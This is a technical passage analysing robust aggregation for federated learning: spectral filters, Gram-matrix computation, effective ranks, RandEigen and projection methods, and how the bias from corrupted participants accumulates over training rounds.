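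For Gaussian vectors, the cap overstates the gain because the median's corruption error is about 0.1 instead of 0.32. The gain measured against the honest average is about 3, close to √f. This agrees with the earlier result that corruption can shift any accurate estimator by about √(εd/n) on such data.

### Bounds and observed errors

All these figures divide one upper bound by another, and a particular attack on particular data may produce a very different ratio.

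The simple arithmetic agrees well with simulations. Anderson and Phillips's standard attack gives the plain mean a corruption error of ε√d, the same order as the coordinate-wise median's error on Gaussian data. With d = 500 and ε = 0.1, the plain mean's total error should therefore be about 2.35 times that of the honest average at n = 500, and 1.67 times at n = 200. In their simulations, the plain mean's error was 2.3 and 1.6 times that of the corrected filter. The gain from filtering shrank as the number of vectors fell, even though d stayed the same.

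Training is less predictable. In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a small network of about 10,000 parameters to recognise images. They split the data very unevenly among 100 participants and sampled ten per round, two of them corrupt. Here b is 1.4 and the cap against the honest average is √7, or about 2.6, so theory predicts little gain. They tested six attacks and a run with no attack, and averaged accuracy over all training rounds. One of the rules they tested, DnC-PMF, is a spectral filter that removes updates with large projections onto the main directions of variation.

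| Rule | Overall accuracy | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 53.1% | 57.8% | 39.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 52.4% | 55.2% | 45.2% |
| Spectral filter (DnC-PMF) | 50.9% | 51.6% | 49.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 44.8% | 48.0% | 35.7% |

The filter was slightly less accurate than the trimmed mean overall, but it had the highest worst-case accuracy of the nine rules tested. Its accuracy hardly changed from one attack to another. When nobody attacked, it was 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the trimmed mean, presumably because it removed honest participants with unusual data. Tripathi and colleagues' own rule, which estimates the main directions from past rounds, reached only 46.4% accuracy overall. They conclude that spectral methods offer no advantage when corrupted updates vary along the same directions as honest ones.

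The earlier tests of the Covariance-bound Agnostic Filter gave almost the opposite result. That filter clearly beat the coordinate-wise rules with five attackers among 15 participants, although the formula limits the gain in a single round to about 2.2. The privacy noise in those tests raises the effective rank, while uneven data probably concentrates the disagreement in a few directions. This may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different networks, data and attacks.

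A model's accuracy also isn't proportional to the error of one average. The model may tolerate a moderate error in every round but fail once the error is larger than the true gradient, because its updates then no longer point in a direction that reduces the loss.

### How small biases accumulate over rounds

A training run computes thousands of averages, one after another. Choi and Kim (2026), in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, write a model's total movement as the learning rate times the sum of its gradients, plus a correction for effects such as changing curvature. Any error in the averages becomes part of that sum.

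Errors add up faster over many rounds when they point the same way. Sampling errors from fresh batches are unrelated from round to round, so over T rounds they add up to about √T times the error of one round. An attacker can push in the same direction every round, so the resulting bias adds up in proportion to T. Suppose each round has a sampling error of 1 and a bias of 0.1. After 100 rounds, both add up to about 10. After 10,000 rounds, the sampling errors add up to about 100 and the bias to 1,000.

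This changes the conclusion for small groups. Suppose again that n = 100 and ε = 0.1, with Gaussian vectors that vary equally in a very large number of directions and whose covariance Σ has trace 1. In each round the sampling error is about 0.1, and so is the bias of a coordinate-wise median. Attackers can still bias a filter by about √(ε tr Σ/n) = 0.03, because a shift of that size is hidden by the honest vectors' random variation.

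| Rounds | Accumulated sampling error | Total error with the median | Total error with a filter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 100 | 32 | 3.1 |

Filtering gains almost nothing in a single round, but its gain approaches √f = 3.2 over a long run. With a filter, the accumulated bias exceeds the accumulated sampling error after about 1/ε rounds, which is only ten here. For training, the average of the honest vectors received therefore seems a better target than μ, because the error relative to that average is the part that can build up.

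The table assumes that no gradient opposes the bias, but the loss usually produces one. If the loss has curvature h along the attacked direction, moving a distance x from the best point creates a gradient of size hx that pulls the model back. The model stops drifting when this gradient cancels the bias β, at x = β/h. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a bias of 0.1, the model settles 0.1 from the best point within a few hundred rounds along a direction with curvature 1. Along a direction with curvature 0.001, it drifts towards a distance of 100 over several hundred thousand rounds. The added loss is β²/(2h), so a persistent bias adds more loss where the curvature is lower. In this example, it adds 0.005 in the first direction and 5 in the second.

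At the stopping point, the true gradient equals the bias, whatever the curvature of the loss. The floor of 4κG² in Allouah and colleagues' guarantee has the same form. But a bound on the gradient limits the distance from the best parameters only if the loss is curved enough.

Over a real training run, a persistent bias can come to make up a larger share of the distance a model moves. When Choi and Kim fine-tuned a model of 3 billion parameters on all their data together, its distance from its starting point was 13.7 after half a pass through the data, 28.2 after two passes and 34.6 after six. Twelve times as much training moved it only 2.5 times as far. A bias that made up 1% of the distance after half a pass, and added the same amount at every step, would make up nearly 5% after six. A falling learning rate would slow this growth. Simple addition also fails for optimisers such as Adam, which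 rescale each coordinate separately, as Choi and Kim note.

A steady push can also expose attackers if the same participants take part in every round, because the server can add up each participant's updates over time. After T rounds, a corrupted participant's steady push has grown T times, while the random part of an honest participant's updates has grown only √T times. After 100 rounds, a push that was just small enough to go undetected in one round is ten times larger relative to the random part. Allouah and colleagues cite defences that use past gradients this way. These defences can't help a phone system that draws new devices each round, and they can mistake honest participants with unusual data for attackers, because those participants also push steadily in one direction.

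### Measured effective ranks

The effective rank of real updates determines whether the gain is closer to the top or bottom row of the first table. Direct measurements of this rank across participants in a large model seem to be missing. *Communication-Efficient Federated Low-Rank Update Algorithm and its Connection to Implicit Regularization* (2024) notes a lack of studies on rank in federated learning and warns that client and server losses differ in rank structure. Several related measurements give a rough idea of the effective rank.

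Papers use different definitions of effective rank, which can disagree widely. Suppose one direction holds half of the total variance and 50 others hold 1% each. The effective rank is 2 if defined as tr Σ/‖Σ‖, but 46 if defined as the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variance. The entropy-based definition that *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) applies to gradients gives 14. The entropy figure is never smaller than tr Σ/‖Σ‖, so using it in the gain formula can only overstate the gain.

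The lowest estimate comes from private fine-tuning. In *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained about 7 million parameters of a language model to classify film reviews, updating every entry of the chosen matrices instead of using low-rank adapters. They collected 2,000 gradients from one run, each averaged over a batch and recorded before the privacy noise was added. The k-th singular value of these gradients fell roughly as k^(−0.6).

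Variances are proportional to the squares of singular values, so they fall as k^(−1.2). The sum 1 + 2^(−1.2) + 3^(−1.2) + … over 2,000 terms is about 4.5, which is the effective rank if the fit holds from the first value. The gradients still included their common mean, which may account for much of the largest singular value. Even if the mean accounts for all of it, the remaining directions have an effective rank of only about 8.

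Li and colleagues also repeated the training with the gradients restricted to the top 10, 20 or 100 directions, and 100 were enough to recover the original performance. They caution that this is one model and one task. The gradients also came from successive steps of a single run, whereas filtering depends on how participants differ within one round. Averaging over a batch removes much of the noise that would make participants' updates differ.

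Larger models give higher figures. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) estimates that 96, 100 and 107 directions hold 95% of the gradient variance in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 200 samples for each. In each model the top 64 directions hold at least 86% of the variance, so the largest must hold at least a 64th of that, and tr Σ/‖Σ‖ can be at most about 74. These gradients seem to be taken with respect to a model's internal activations, which have a few thousand coordinates, and not its parameters, so they are weak evidence about updates.

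If updates had effective ranks similar to these figures, the bounds for data with limited variance would give the following gains from filtering at ε = 0.1.

| Effective rank | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 70 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 8.2 |

At an effective rank of 5, the comparison depends on constants, and the trimmed mean has a better proven guarantee than the Covariance-bound Agnostic Filter. At an effective rank of 70, filtering is clearly better in theory, but only by a single-digit factor, even with a million participants.

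Choi and Kim's data come closest to a set of participants with different tasks. They computed one gradient for each of 136 datasets on their 3-billion-parameter model. They describe the conflicts between datasets as far from isotropic, with a few main directions separating the groups. They don't report an effective rank, but the lengths of the gradients differed by up to a factor of seven, which alone can make the effective rank small. If 135 perpendicular updates had length 1 and one had length 7, the effective rank would be about 4. Rescaling all updates to the same length would raise it to about 135.

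Noise raises the effective rank, and even averaged gradients contain substantial noise. On 100 of these datasets, Choi and Kim compared a gradient from 200 examples with one from 1,000. The mean cosine similarity was 0.85, so about 28% of one gradient's squared length was orthogonal to the other. Updates that are computed from small batches or include privacy noise may therefore have a much higher effective rank than any of these figures, in which case √f becomes the relevant limit.

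In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) analyse the gradients of individual text sequences for one weight matrix at a time, and find that the concentration of the spectrum varies between matrices. So a low effective rank in one attention layer doesn't establish that the whole update has one.

Small samples can also make the effective rank look low. Billa uses 200 gradients per measurement, so the result can't exceed 200 even if the true effective rank is a billion. A server can check for this by measuring 50, 100 and then 200 trusted updates. If the result stays near 5, the disagreement is concentrated in a few directions. If it doubles each time, the sample size is limiting it, and the true effective rank could be far higher.

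## Fitting the computation to a billion parameters

A single-digit gain is worthwhile only if the filter takes little computation. Suppose a server receives n = 100 updates to a model with d = 10⁹ parameters. At four bytes per number, the vectors occupy 400 GB, and a plain average needs nd = 10¹¹ additions. A coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean sorts a billion lists of 100 numbers. Each sort takes about n log₂ n ≈ 660 comparisons, for a total of about 7 × 10¹¹.

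A filter that first computes the covariance matrix Σ needs nd² = 10²⁰ multiplications, about as many additions, and four exabytes of storage. Lee and colleagues treat these requirements as the main practical obstacle to filtering. But a filter needs only the largest variance along any direction and each vector's distance from the mean along that direction, and the server can get both from a 100 by 100 table of numbers.

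### Filtering from the Gram matrix

The Gram matrix G holds the inner product of every pair of vectors, Gᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ. Computing it takes n²d = 10¹³ multiply-adds, or half that if the server computes each pair only once. G has 10,000 entries and fits in 80 KB.

Let pᵢ be vector i's share of the total weight, so that the weighted mean is m = Σpᵢxᵢ. The server can find the inner products of the deviations from m without computing m:

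Kᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − m)·(xⱼ − m) = Gᵢⱼ − qᵢ − qⱼ + Σₖpₖqₖ, where qᵢ = ΣⱼGᵢⱼpⱼ.

It then forms the n by n matrix B with entries Bᵢⱼ = √(pᵢpⱼ)Kᵢⱼ. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the weighted covariance matrix. To see why, let Y be the n by d matrix whose i-th row is √pᵢ(xᵢ − m). The covariance matrix is YᵀY and B is YYᵀ, and two such products always share their nonzero eigenvalues. If λ is the top eigenvalue of B and u its unit eigenvector, the direction of largest variance is v = Yᵀu/√λ, and the filter's scores are

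sᵢ = (v·(xᵢ − m))² = λuᵢ²/pᵢ.

These are the exact scores, and the server never has to write down v, which has a billion entries.

We can check these formulas on the four honest vectors from the earlier examples, (5, 3), (1, −1), (4, 0) and (2, 2). For the first vector, G₁₁ = 34, q₁ = (34 + 2 + 20 + 16)/4 = 18 and the last term is 10, so K₁₁ = 34 − 36 + 10 = 8, which is the squared length of its deviation, (2, 2). Computing the other entries gives a matrix B with eigenvalues 4, 1, 0 and 0, and the nonzero ones match the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The top eigenvector is u = (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, so the first vector's score is 4 × 0.5/0.25 = 8, as expected.

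An inner product is a sum over coordinates, so the server can compute G one block of coordinates at a time and add up the results. A block of 10 million coordinates from all 100 vectors takes 4 GB. If the vectors are spread over several machines, each machine can compute a table of inner products for the coordinates it holds and send that 80 KB table to the others. The result is the same as filtering the full vectors, whereas filtering each block separately loses the guarantee.

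Once the filter's weights are final, the server reads the vectors a second time to compute their weighted average. The pseudocode below implements the Covariance-bound Agnostic Filter, which needs no variance threshold.

```
# First pass over the data
G = n-by-n table of zeros, in 64-bit numbers
for each block of coordinates:
    X = this block of all n vectors, minus a reference vector
    G = G + X Xᵀ

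# Filtering, using only G
w[i] = 1 for every i
best = infinity
while sum(w) >= n - 2f:
    p = w / sum(w)
    q = G p
    K[i,j] = G[i,j] - q[i] - q[j] + p·q
    B[i,j] = sqrt(p[i] p[j]) K[i,j]
    λ, u = top eigenvalue and unit eigenvector of B
    if λ < best:
        best = λ
        saved = p
    if λ = 0: stop filtering
    s[i] = λ u[i]² / p[i] where p[i] > 0, otherwise 0
    w[i] = w[i] (1 - s[i] / max(s))

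# Second pass over the data
for each block of coordinates:
    output = sum over i of saved[i] x[i]
```

For a filter with a threshold, the loop ends when λ falls below it, and the current p supplies the weights.

The middle part takes almost no time. Finding all the eigenvectors of a 100 by 100 matrix takes a few million operations, and with f = 10 the loop runs at most 21 times. Reading the data takes longer than computing G. A processor that does 10¹³ multiply-adds per second can compute G in one second, but reading the 400 GB from disk at 5 GB per second takes 80 seconds, and the second pass takes another 80.

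Rounding errors in G can distort K when the updates share a large mean. Suppose the mean has length 1,000 and the updates deviate from it by about 1. The entries of G are then about a million, where 32-bit numbers are spaced 0.06 apart, but the entries of K are only about 1. Subtracting the same reference vector, such as the previous round's average, from every update shrinks the entries of G and leaves K unchanged. The server should also reject extremely large values at the start, because a single coordinate of 10²⁰ overflows 32-bit arithmetic when squared.

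The same table has other uses. The trace of the weighted covariance is ΣpᵢKᵢᵢ, so the server can get the effective rank without extra work, and Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ is the squared distance between two vectors. Krum, the geometric median, nearest neighbour mixing and the reweighting methods of Oliveira and colleagues all compute their weights using only such quantities, so they can use G too. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can't, because G doesn't record individual coordinates.

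### Power iteration on the data

Power iteration also avoids forming Σ. It starts from a random direction v, replaces it with the sum over i of pᵢ(xᵢ − m)((xᵢ − m)·v), rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each step stretches v most along the directions of largest variance, so v turns towards the top eigenvector. A step takes about 2·n·d multiply-adds, or 2 × 10¹¹ here.

The number of steps depends on how much the largest variance exceeds the next largest. If it is twice as large, about ten steps are enough. If many directions are nearly tied, finding one whose variance is within a fraction η of the maximum takes on the order of (log d)/η steps (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018, *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*). With a billion parameters and η = 0.1, that is about 200 steps, ignoring constants.

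Power iteration takes 2ndR multiply-adds, where R is the total number of steps over all the filter's passes. The Gram matrix takes n²d, so the two are equal at n = 2R. For a filter that makes five passes of 20 steps each, R = 100, and the Gram matrix takes fewer multiply-adds only when n is below 200, or below 400 if the server computes the inner product of each pair only once. If the number of passes grows in proportion to n, as it can for a soft filter, the Gram matrix may take fewer at any n.

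Counting multiply-adds makes power iteration look faster than it is. Every step reads all the data but does only two multiply-adds with each number, so its speed is limited by how fast the data can be read. On a processor that can do 100 multiply-adds in the time it takes to read one number, computing the whole Gram matrix for n = 100 takes about as long as one step of power iteration. With R = 100, the break-even point then moves to about n = 10,000, so for a server with 20 or 100 participants there is little reason to use anything but the Gram matrix.

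### The nearly linear-time algorithms

Theoretical work on speed has mostly focused on the opposite case, with more vectors than coordinates. In that case, an attacker can split the corrupted vectors among d perpendicular directions and force an ordinary filter to make on the order of d passes. Each pass takes about nd operations, for a total of about nd². With 100 vectors, the filter makes at most 100 passes, so this can't happen.

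Cheng and colleagues gave the first method whose running time is nearly proportional to nd, the size of the input, when ε is fixed. It keeps a guess ν at the mean and looks for the weights that make

largest eigenvalue of Σwᵢ(xᵢ − ν)(xᵢ − ν)ᵀ

as small as possible, subject to the usual cap of 1/((1 − ε)n) on each weight. Fixing ν makes this a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem with fast approximate solvers.

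If the honest variance is 1 in every direction and the guess ν lies a distance r from μ, the smallest eigenvalue that any weighting can achieve is close to 1 + r². A guess that is off by 3 therefore gives a value near 10. When the value is close to 1, the algorithm stops and returns the weighted mean, which is more accurate than the guess. Ignoring constants, if ε = 0.01, a guess within 0.21 of μ gives a weighted mean within 0.021 of μ.

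When the value is large, the solver also produces a certificate that no permitted weights would make it small. The certificate is a weighted collection of directions, and its main direction lies within about 35 degrees of the line between ν and μ. The algorithm moves the guess along that direction by its estimate of r, which brings the guess at least a quarter closer to μ. The main direction could point toward μ or away from it, so the algorithm tries both ways and keeps the one with the smaller eigenvalue.

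The first guess is the coordinate-wise median. At d = 10⁹ and ε = 0.1, its error under the all-ones attack was about 4,400, and about 32 moves would reduce it to below 0.5. The number of moves grows only with log d.

Each move takes a lot of computation, though. The running time is of order nd/ε⁶, ignoring logarithms, and 1/ε⁶ is a million at ε = 0.1. With n = 100, that comes to 10¹⁷ operations, 10,000 times as many as for the Gram matrix. The method would take fewer operations only with more than a million vectors. Its accuracy guarantee also requires at least order d/(ε² log(1/ε)) vectors, or about 40 billion here.

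Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, removed the factor of 1/ε⁶. Their filter uses the matrix U described earlier to score each vector along many directions at once. U spreads a total weight of 1 over perpendicular directions to maximise α times the weighted average variance plus the entropy, which is higher when the weight is spread more evenly.

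The version with a guarantee builds U in each round from the sum of all the covariance matrices so far, divided by the top eigenvalue at the start. A direction gains weight in U while its variance stays high. Once the filter has down-weighted the vectors responsible, that direction stops gaining weight and others catch up. Whenever the average variance under U is large, one round of down-weighting cuts it to a third or less and removes more weight from corrupted vectors than from honest ones. After order log d rounds, the top eigenvalue has fallen by at least a quarter, and repeating this process order log d times brings it down to a constant. The total is about (log d)² rounds instead of up to d.

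U has d² entries, so the algorithm never computes it. The score (xᵢ − m)ᵀU(xᵢ − m) is the squared length of U^(1/2)(xᵢ − m), and a few random projections estimate that length well. To compute these projections, the algorithm multiplies a few random vectors by a polynomial that approximates the matrix exponential. This requires only matrix-vector products, like those in power iteration. The proof still holds if the estimated scores are within 1% of the true ones.

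At d = 10⁹, (log d)² is about 430. Even if each round needed only one such product, the total would be 9 × 10¹³ multiply-adds, nine times the cost of the Gram matrix. With few vectors the server can do better by computing the basic quantum entropy scores exactly from B. If λₖ and uₖ are the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of B, vector i's score is proportional to

(1/pᵢ) Σₖ λₖ exp(αλₖ) uₖᵢ²,

where uₖᵢ is the i-th entry of uₖ. The server can therefore have the benefit of many directions at almost no extra cost.

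Dong and colleagues prove an error bound of order √ε + √(d/n), up to logarithms, when the honest data has variance at most 1 in every direction. At n = 100 and d = 10⁹, the second term is over 3,000, so the bound gives no useful limit on the error attackers add. In their outlier-detection experiments, they rescaled the data with a matrix estimated from clean examples to make the honest variance about equal in every direction. A full matrix of that kind would again have 10¹⁸ entries for a billion-parameter model.

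### RandEigen

Lee and colleagues designed RandEigen for neural network training. It reduces the dimension of the vectors with a random projection and then runs a randomised filter on the projected vectors.

1. Multiply the n by d matrix of vectors by a d by k matrix of random Gaussian numbers with variance 1/k, where k = (log d)/0.1². This gives n vectors of length k.
2. Use power iteration to estimate the top eigenvalue and eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
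3. Stop if the eigenvalue differs from that of the previous pass by no more than one part in 100,000.
4. Stop if (1 − 5ε)n vectors or fewer remain.
5. Delete each vector with a probability equal to its distance from the mean along the eigenvector, divided by the largest such distance. Return to step 2, for at most 2εn passes.
6. Output the plain average of the surviving vectors at full length.

The projection roughly preserves lengths and distances. At d = 10⁹, k is about 2,070, and power iteration takes about 43 steps on a matrix of that size.

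Step 3 replaces the variance threshold with a test of whether the top eigenvalue has stopped changing. According to the proof, each pass lowers this eigenvalue on average while the remaining bias is large, so an eigenvalue that has stopped changing means the bias is small. With few participants, this test will rarely end the run, because every pass deletes at least the furthest vector, and removing one vector in 100 normally changes the eigenvalue by far more than one part in 100,000.

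One of the other two limits will usually apply first. If the distances along the eigenvector follow a bell curve, the average distance among 100 vectors is about 30% of the largest, so each pass deletes about 30% of the vectors. With ε = 0.1 and no attack, RandEigen would stop after two or three passes with roughly 35 to 50 of the 100 honest vectors left. Averaging fewer honest vectors makes the result noisier, though Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in training without attackers.

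The proven bound is weak. The expected error is at most

√20(2/ε + 2) × √‖Σ‖,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the honest vectors. The factor is about 98 at ε = 0.1, but the theorem covers ε only up to 1/12, where it is 116. It also grows as the corruption shrinks, reaching about 900 at ε = 0.01, whereas the best possible error falls in proportion to √ε. Lee and colleagues call the bound near-optimal because it doesn't contain d, which treats ε as a constant.

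The 1/ε comes from the proof's threshold for a harmless vector, which must lie within about 2√20/ε honest standard deviations of the honest average in every direction. The proof shows only that the output ends up about that close to the honest average.

For a small group, much simpler rules have better guarantees. With n = 100 and eight corrupted vectors, RandEigen's factor is 121. No honest vector can be more than √92 = 9.6 times √‖Σ‖ from the honest average, since a longer deviation would by itself push the variance in its direction above ‖Σ‖. Copying any one honest vector would therefore beat RandEigen's bound, if the server could identify one. The 92 honest vectors vary in at most 91 directions, which limits the trimmed mean's factor to √(91 × 8/84) = 2.9. The Covariance-bound Agnostic Filter's factor is 0.79. RandEigen may do far better in practice than its bound, but the bound gives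 no reason to prefer it for a group this small.

The 2018 and 2019 algorithms combined a quasi-linear running time, meaning nd times logarithmic factors, with a near-optimal error bound before RandEigen did. The 2018 algorithm is nearly linear for any fixed ε. The 2019 one is nearly linear in every parameter, with an error term of √ε where RandEigen has one of order 1/ε. Dong and colleagues also mention another group that independently reached a nearly linear time in 2019. Lee and colleagues cite neither of the first two algorithms and wrongly describe RandEigen as the first aggregator with both properties. They say that, to the best of their knowledge, all earlier methods with such error bounds take at least order nd² time. RandEigen does improve on the first two algorithms by not assuming a bound on the honest variance.

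RandEigen is not fast at n = 100 either. Its projection matrix has no zeros, so applying it takes ndk = 2 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds, about 20 times as many as the Gram matrix. Storing the projection matrix's 2 × 10¹² entries takes 8 TB, unless the server regenerates them in pieces from a random seed. The scores from the projected vectors are also approximate, while those from the Gram matrix are exact. The projection takes less arithmetic than the Gram matrix only when n exceeds k, at about 2,000 vectors.

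The published timings compare RandEigen with earlier filters that build covariance matrices for 1,000 coordinates at a time. For an image classifier with about 260,000 parameters and 100 participants, RandEigen took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per round, and the earlier filters took 32 to 42 seconds. Computing the Gram matrix for that model takes 2.6 × 10⁹ multiply-adds, which an ordinary laptop can do in under a second.

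The timings for BERT, a language model, are hard to believe, so they are poor evidence of how either method scales. BERT has 512 times as many parameters as the image classifier, and with 20 participants the server had about 100 times as much data to process. Yet the reported times are only 1.6 to 1.8 seconds for RandEigen and 35 to 38 seconds for the earlier filters. Three of the six times for the earlier filters on BERT are identical, to the hundredth of a second, to times reported for the image classifier.

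### Projected Dimensionality Reduction

*Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a projection matrix that is mostly zeros to speed up rules that depend on distances between vectors, such as Krum and the geometric median. The server shortens the vectors to length k, runs the rule on the short versions to get a weight for each participant, and applies those weights to the full vectors. The method can't speed up coordinate-wise rules, since each projected coordinate mixes many original ones. Zuo and colleagues did not test it with a spectral filter, but a soft filter would fit because it also produces weights.

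The guarantee requires the projection to preserve the squared length of every combination of the n vectors to within a fraction η. This holds with probability 1 − δ if

k ≥ (18/η²)(n + 2 log(2/δ)),

and the bound on the squared error then grows by a factor of (1 + η)/(1 − η). The default is k = 4,096. For 50 participants and δ = 0.01, that gives η = 0.52 and a factor of about 3. For 100 participants the factor is about 5.6, and bringing η down to 0.1 would take a k of nearly 200,000.

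Zuo and colleagues put the computation for the projection at order nd, the least possible because the server has to read every number, but this leaves out a large constant. By default, one in eight entries of the projection matrix is nonzero, so each coordinate of each vector contributes to 4,096/8 = 512 of the projected coordinates. At n = 100 and d = 10⁹, the projection therefore takes 5 × 10¹³ additions, five times the number of multiply-adds for the full Gram matrix. A much sparser matrix would need fewer additions, but it is less reliable for vectors whose length is concentrated in a few coordinates.

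In tests with 50 participants on standard image datasets, the projection cut the time for Krum from about 8 or 9 seconds to 0.07–0.24 seconds. It cut the time for the geometric median from 1–3 seconds to 0.1–0.4 seconds in most runs. Accuracy usually stayed about the same. It fell most clearly with Bulyan, a rule that builds on Krum, by up to seven percentage points when 30% of the participants were corrupt.

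Most of this speedup probably comes from a slow baseline. Krum needs all the pairwise distances, which can be computed from the Gram matrix with 2,500 multiply-adds per coordinate at n = 50. The projection needs about 25,600 additions per coordinate. Since it ran 100 times faster despite doing ten times the arithmetic, the original Krum must have spent its time on something else, such as handling each pair of vectors separately. The reported times also hardly changed when Zuo and colleagues varied settings that should have changed the projection's arithmetic 16-fold.

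### Aggregation and training costs compared

The table lists the estimates for n = 100 and d = 10⁹. They omit unknown constants and, for the two theoretical algorithms, further logarithmic factors.

| Method | Operations |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 10¹¹ |
| Coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| Filter using the Gram matrix | 10¹³ |
| Filter using power iteration, 100 steps | 2 × 10¹³ |
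| Projected Dimensionality Reduction | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Fast quantum entropy scoring (Dong and colleagues) | at least 9 × 10¹³ |
| RandEigen (Lee and colleagues) | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Semidefinite programs (Cheng and colleagues), ε = 0.1 | 10¹⁷ |
| Filter using the full covariance matrix | 10²⁰ |

Computing the Gram matrix takes about 15 times as many operations as a coordinate-wise median. The difference in running time should be much smaller, because processors multiply matrices very efficiently and both methods have to read the same 400 GB.

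For most robust aggregation methods, aggregation's share of the training computation doesn't grow with the size of the model, as Zuo and colleagues warn it does, because the computation for training grows with d too. A common estimate for language models is three multiply-adds per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), one to make the prediction and two to compute the gradient. If each participant trains on B tokens per round, the whole group does 3ndB multiply-adds. The Gram matrix takes n²d, which is n/(3B) of the training computation, whatever the size of the model.

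With 100 participants, computing the Gram matrix takes as much work as training on 33 tokens per participant. If each participant processes a million tokens per round, this adds about 0.003% to the total computation. The equivalent figures are about 170 tokens for Projected Dimensionality Reduction and 690 for RandEigen's projection, so any of the three would add little computation. Communication is a bigger concern, because a participant uploading at 100 megabits per second needs more than five minutes to send a 4 GB update.

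The number of vectors matters much more than the number of parameters, as the three settings from the beginning show.

| Setting | Size of all vectors | Multiply-adds for the Gram matrix | Tokens per vector at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone keyboard, n = 6,500, d = 10 million | 260 GB | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 2,200 |
| Open internet run, n = 17, d = 72 billion | 4.9 TB | 2 × 10¹³ | 6 |
| Private training, n = 517,989, d = 1 billion | 2.1 PB | 3 × 10²⁰ | 173,000 |

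The sizes assume uncompressed 32-bit numbers. Filtering adds almost no computation to the open internet run. For the phone keyboard, it could take as much computation as the training itself if each phone contributes only a couple of thousand tokens, and power iteration or a projection may take less.

In private training, each vector is the gradient from a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, so the Gram matrix would take about 170 times as much computation as the training step. Storing the gradients would take 2.1 petabytes. Power iteration could avoid this storage by recomputing them, but each iteration would then take at least about as much computation as a training step. Averaging the gradients in groups of 1,000 would reduce n to 518 and make the Gram matrix easy to compute again, but if even 1% of the sequences were corrupt, nearly every group would include several corrupt ones.

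## Checking shortcuts and results in model training

When there are few participants, a server can use the Gram matrix to filter whole updates with little computation. In the first training experiments with spectral filters, Zhu and colleagues instead cut each update into blocks of 1,000 coordinates, filtered each block separately and joined the results, to avoid a covariance matrix with d² entries.

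### Filtering in blocks

Filtering blocks of coordinates separately loses the guarantee that comes with filtering whole vectors. If the honest variance is at most 1 in every direction, a filter's error is about √ε. When the server filters B blocks separately, each block can have an error of this size. The blocks share no coordinates, so the squared errors add up to about εB, and the total error is about √(εB). For a billion parameters split into a million blocks of 1,000, the error bound is 1,000 times that of a filter on whole vectors. A coordinate-wise rule in effect uses blocks of one coordinate, so the factor is √d, or about 32,000.

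The variance certificate shows why filtering each block separately can miss a large shift in the mean. With ε = 0.1 and a threshold of 1.4, an attacker can shift the mean of one block by 0.24. Over 1,000 blocks, shifts of that size add up to 0.24 × √1,000 = 7.6. In the whole vectors, this would add at least 0.9 × 7.6²/0.1 ≈ 520 to the variance along the direction of the shift, and any filter would act on it. But the variance within each block stays at or below 1.4, so the separate filters remove nothing.

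By contrast, adding the blocks' inner products into one Gram matrix loses nothing, because the filter then gives each participant a single weight for all its coordinates. Separate filters can remove a participant's weight in one block and keep it in the next.

Filtering each block of coordinates separately doesn't save work when n is small. Building a covariance matrix for every block of 1,000 coordinates takes 1,000nd multiply-adds, which at n = 100 is ten times the n²d for the Gram matrix. Larger blocks take much more time and improve accuracy only slowly. When Lee and colleagues raised the block size from 1,000 to 5,000, the time per training step rose from about 35 seconds to 263, while the error bound would have fallen only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

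A better reason for separate filters is that layers differ in scale, so one layer with large updates can dominate the top eigenvalue. The server can instead rescale each layer's inner products before adding them up. It still gets one set of weights, but the guarantee then applies to the rescaled vectors.

The factor √B is a worst case. If each block's threshold is scaled to the variance of the honest vectors in that block, the squared error is about ε times the sum of the blocks' largest variances. This sum can't exceed tr Σ, so at an effective rank of 5 the shortcut would increase the error bound by a factor of at most √5. But Zhu and colleagues' implementation used the same fixed threshold for every block, which gives an attacker as much room to shift the average in blocks where the honest vectors hardly vary as in other blocks.

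Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, confirmed this loss by training image classifiers with 320,000 to 1.7 million parameters. They used block-wise filters and 100 participants, 20 of them corrupt. In several cases, their attack reduced accuracy from over 80% to below 10%. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, while earlier attacks on the same filters had reduced it by less than five percentage points. The measured error grew in proportion to √d, almost exactly as the theory predicts.

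Limiting what the attackers could see, or how many of them there were, gave only partial protection. When they could see only their own honest updates, accuracy still fell by 86 points on digits, 65 on pictures of clothing and 26 on a harder set of colour photographs. With only 5% of participants corrupt, accuracy on clothing still fell by 74 points.

### Is the computational bottleneck fundamental?

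Choudhary and colleagues argue that block-wise filtering is hard to avoid because any accurate robust mean estimator faces the same computational bottleneck. They prove this for a particular family of datasets, in which the difference between the plain average and a robust average points towards the corrupted vectors. Those vectors can be used to compute the direction of largest variance quickly, so a fast robust estimator would also provide a fast way to find that direction.

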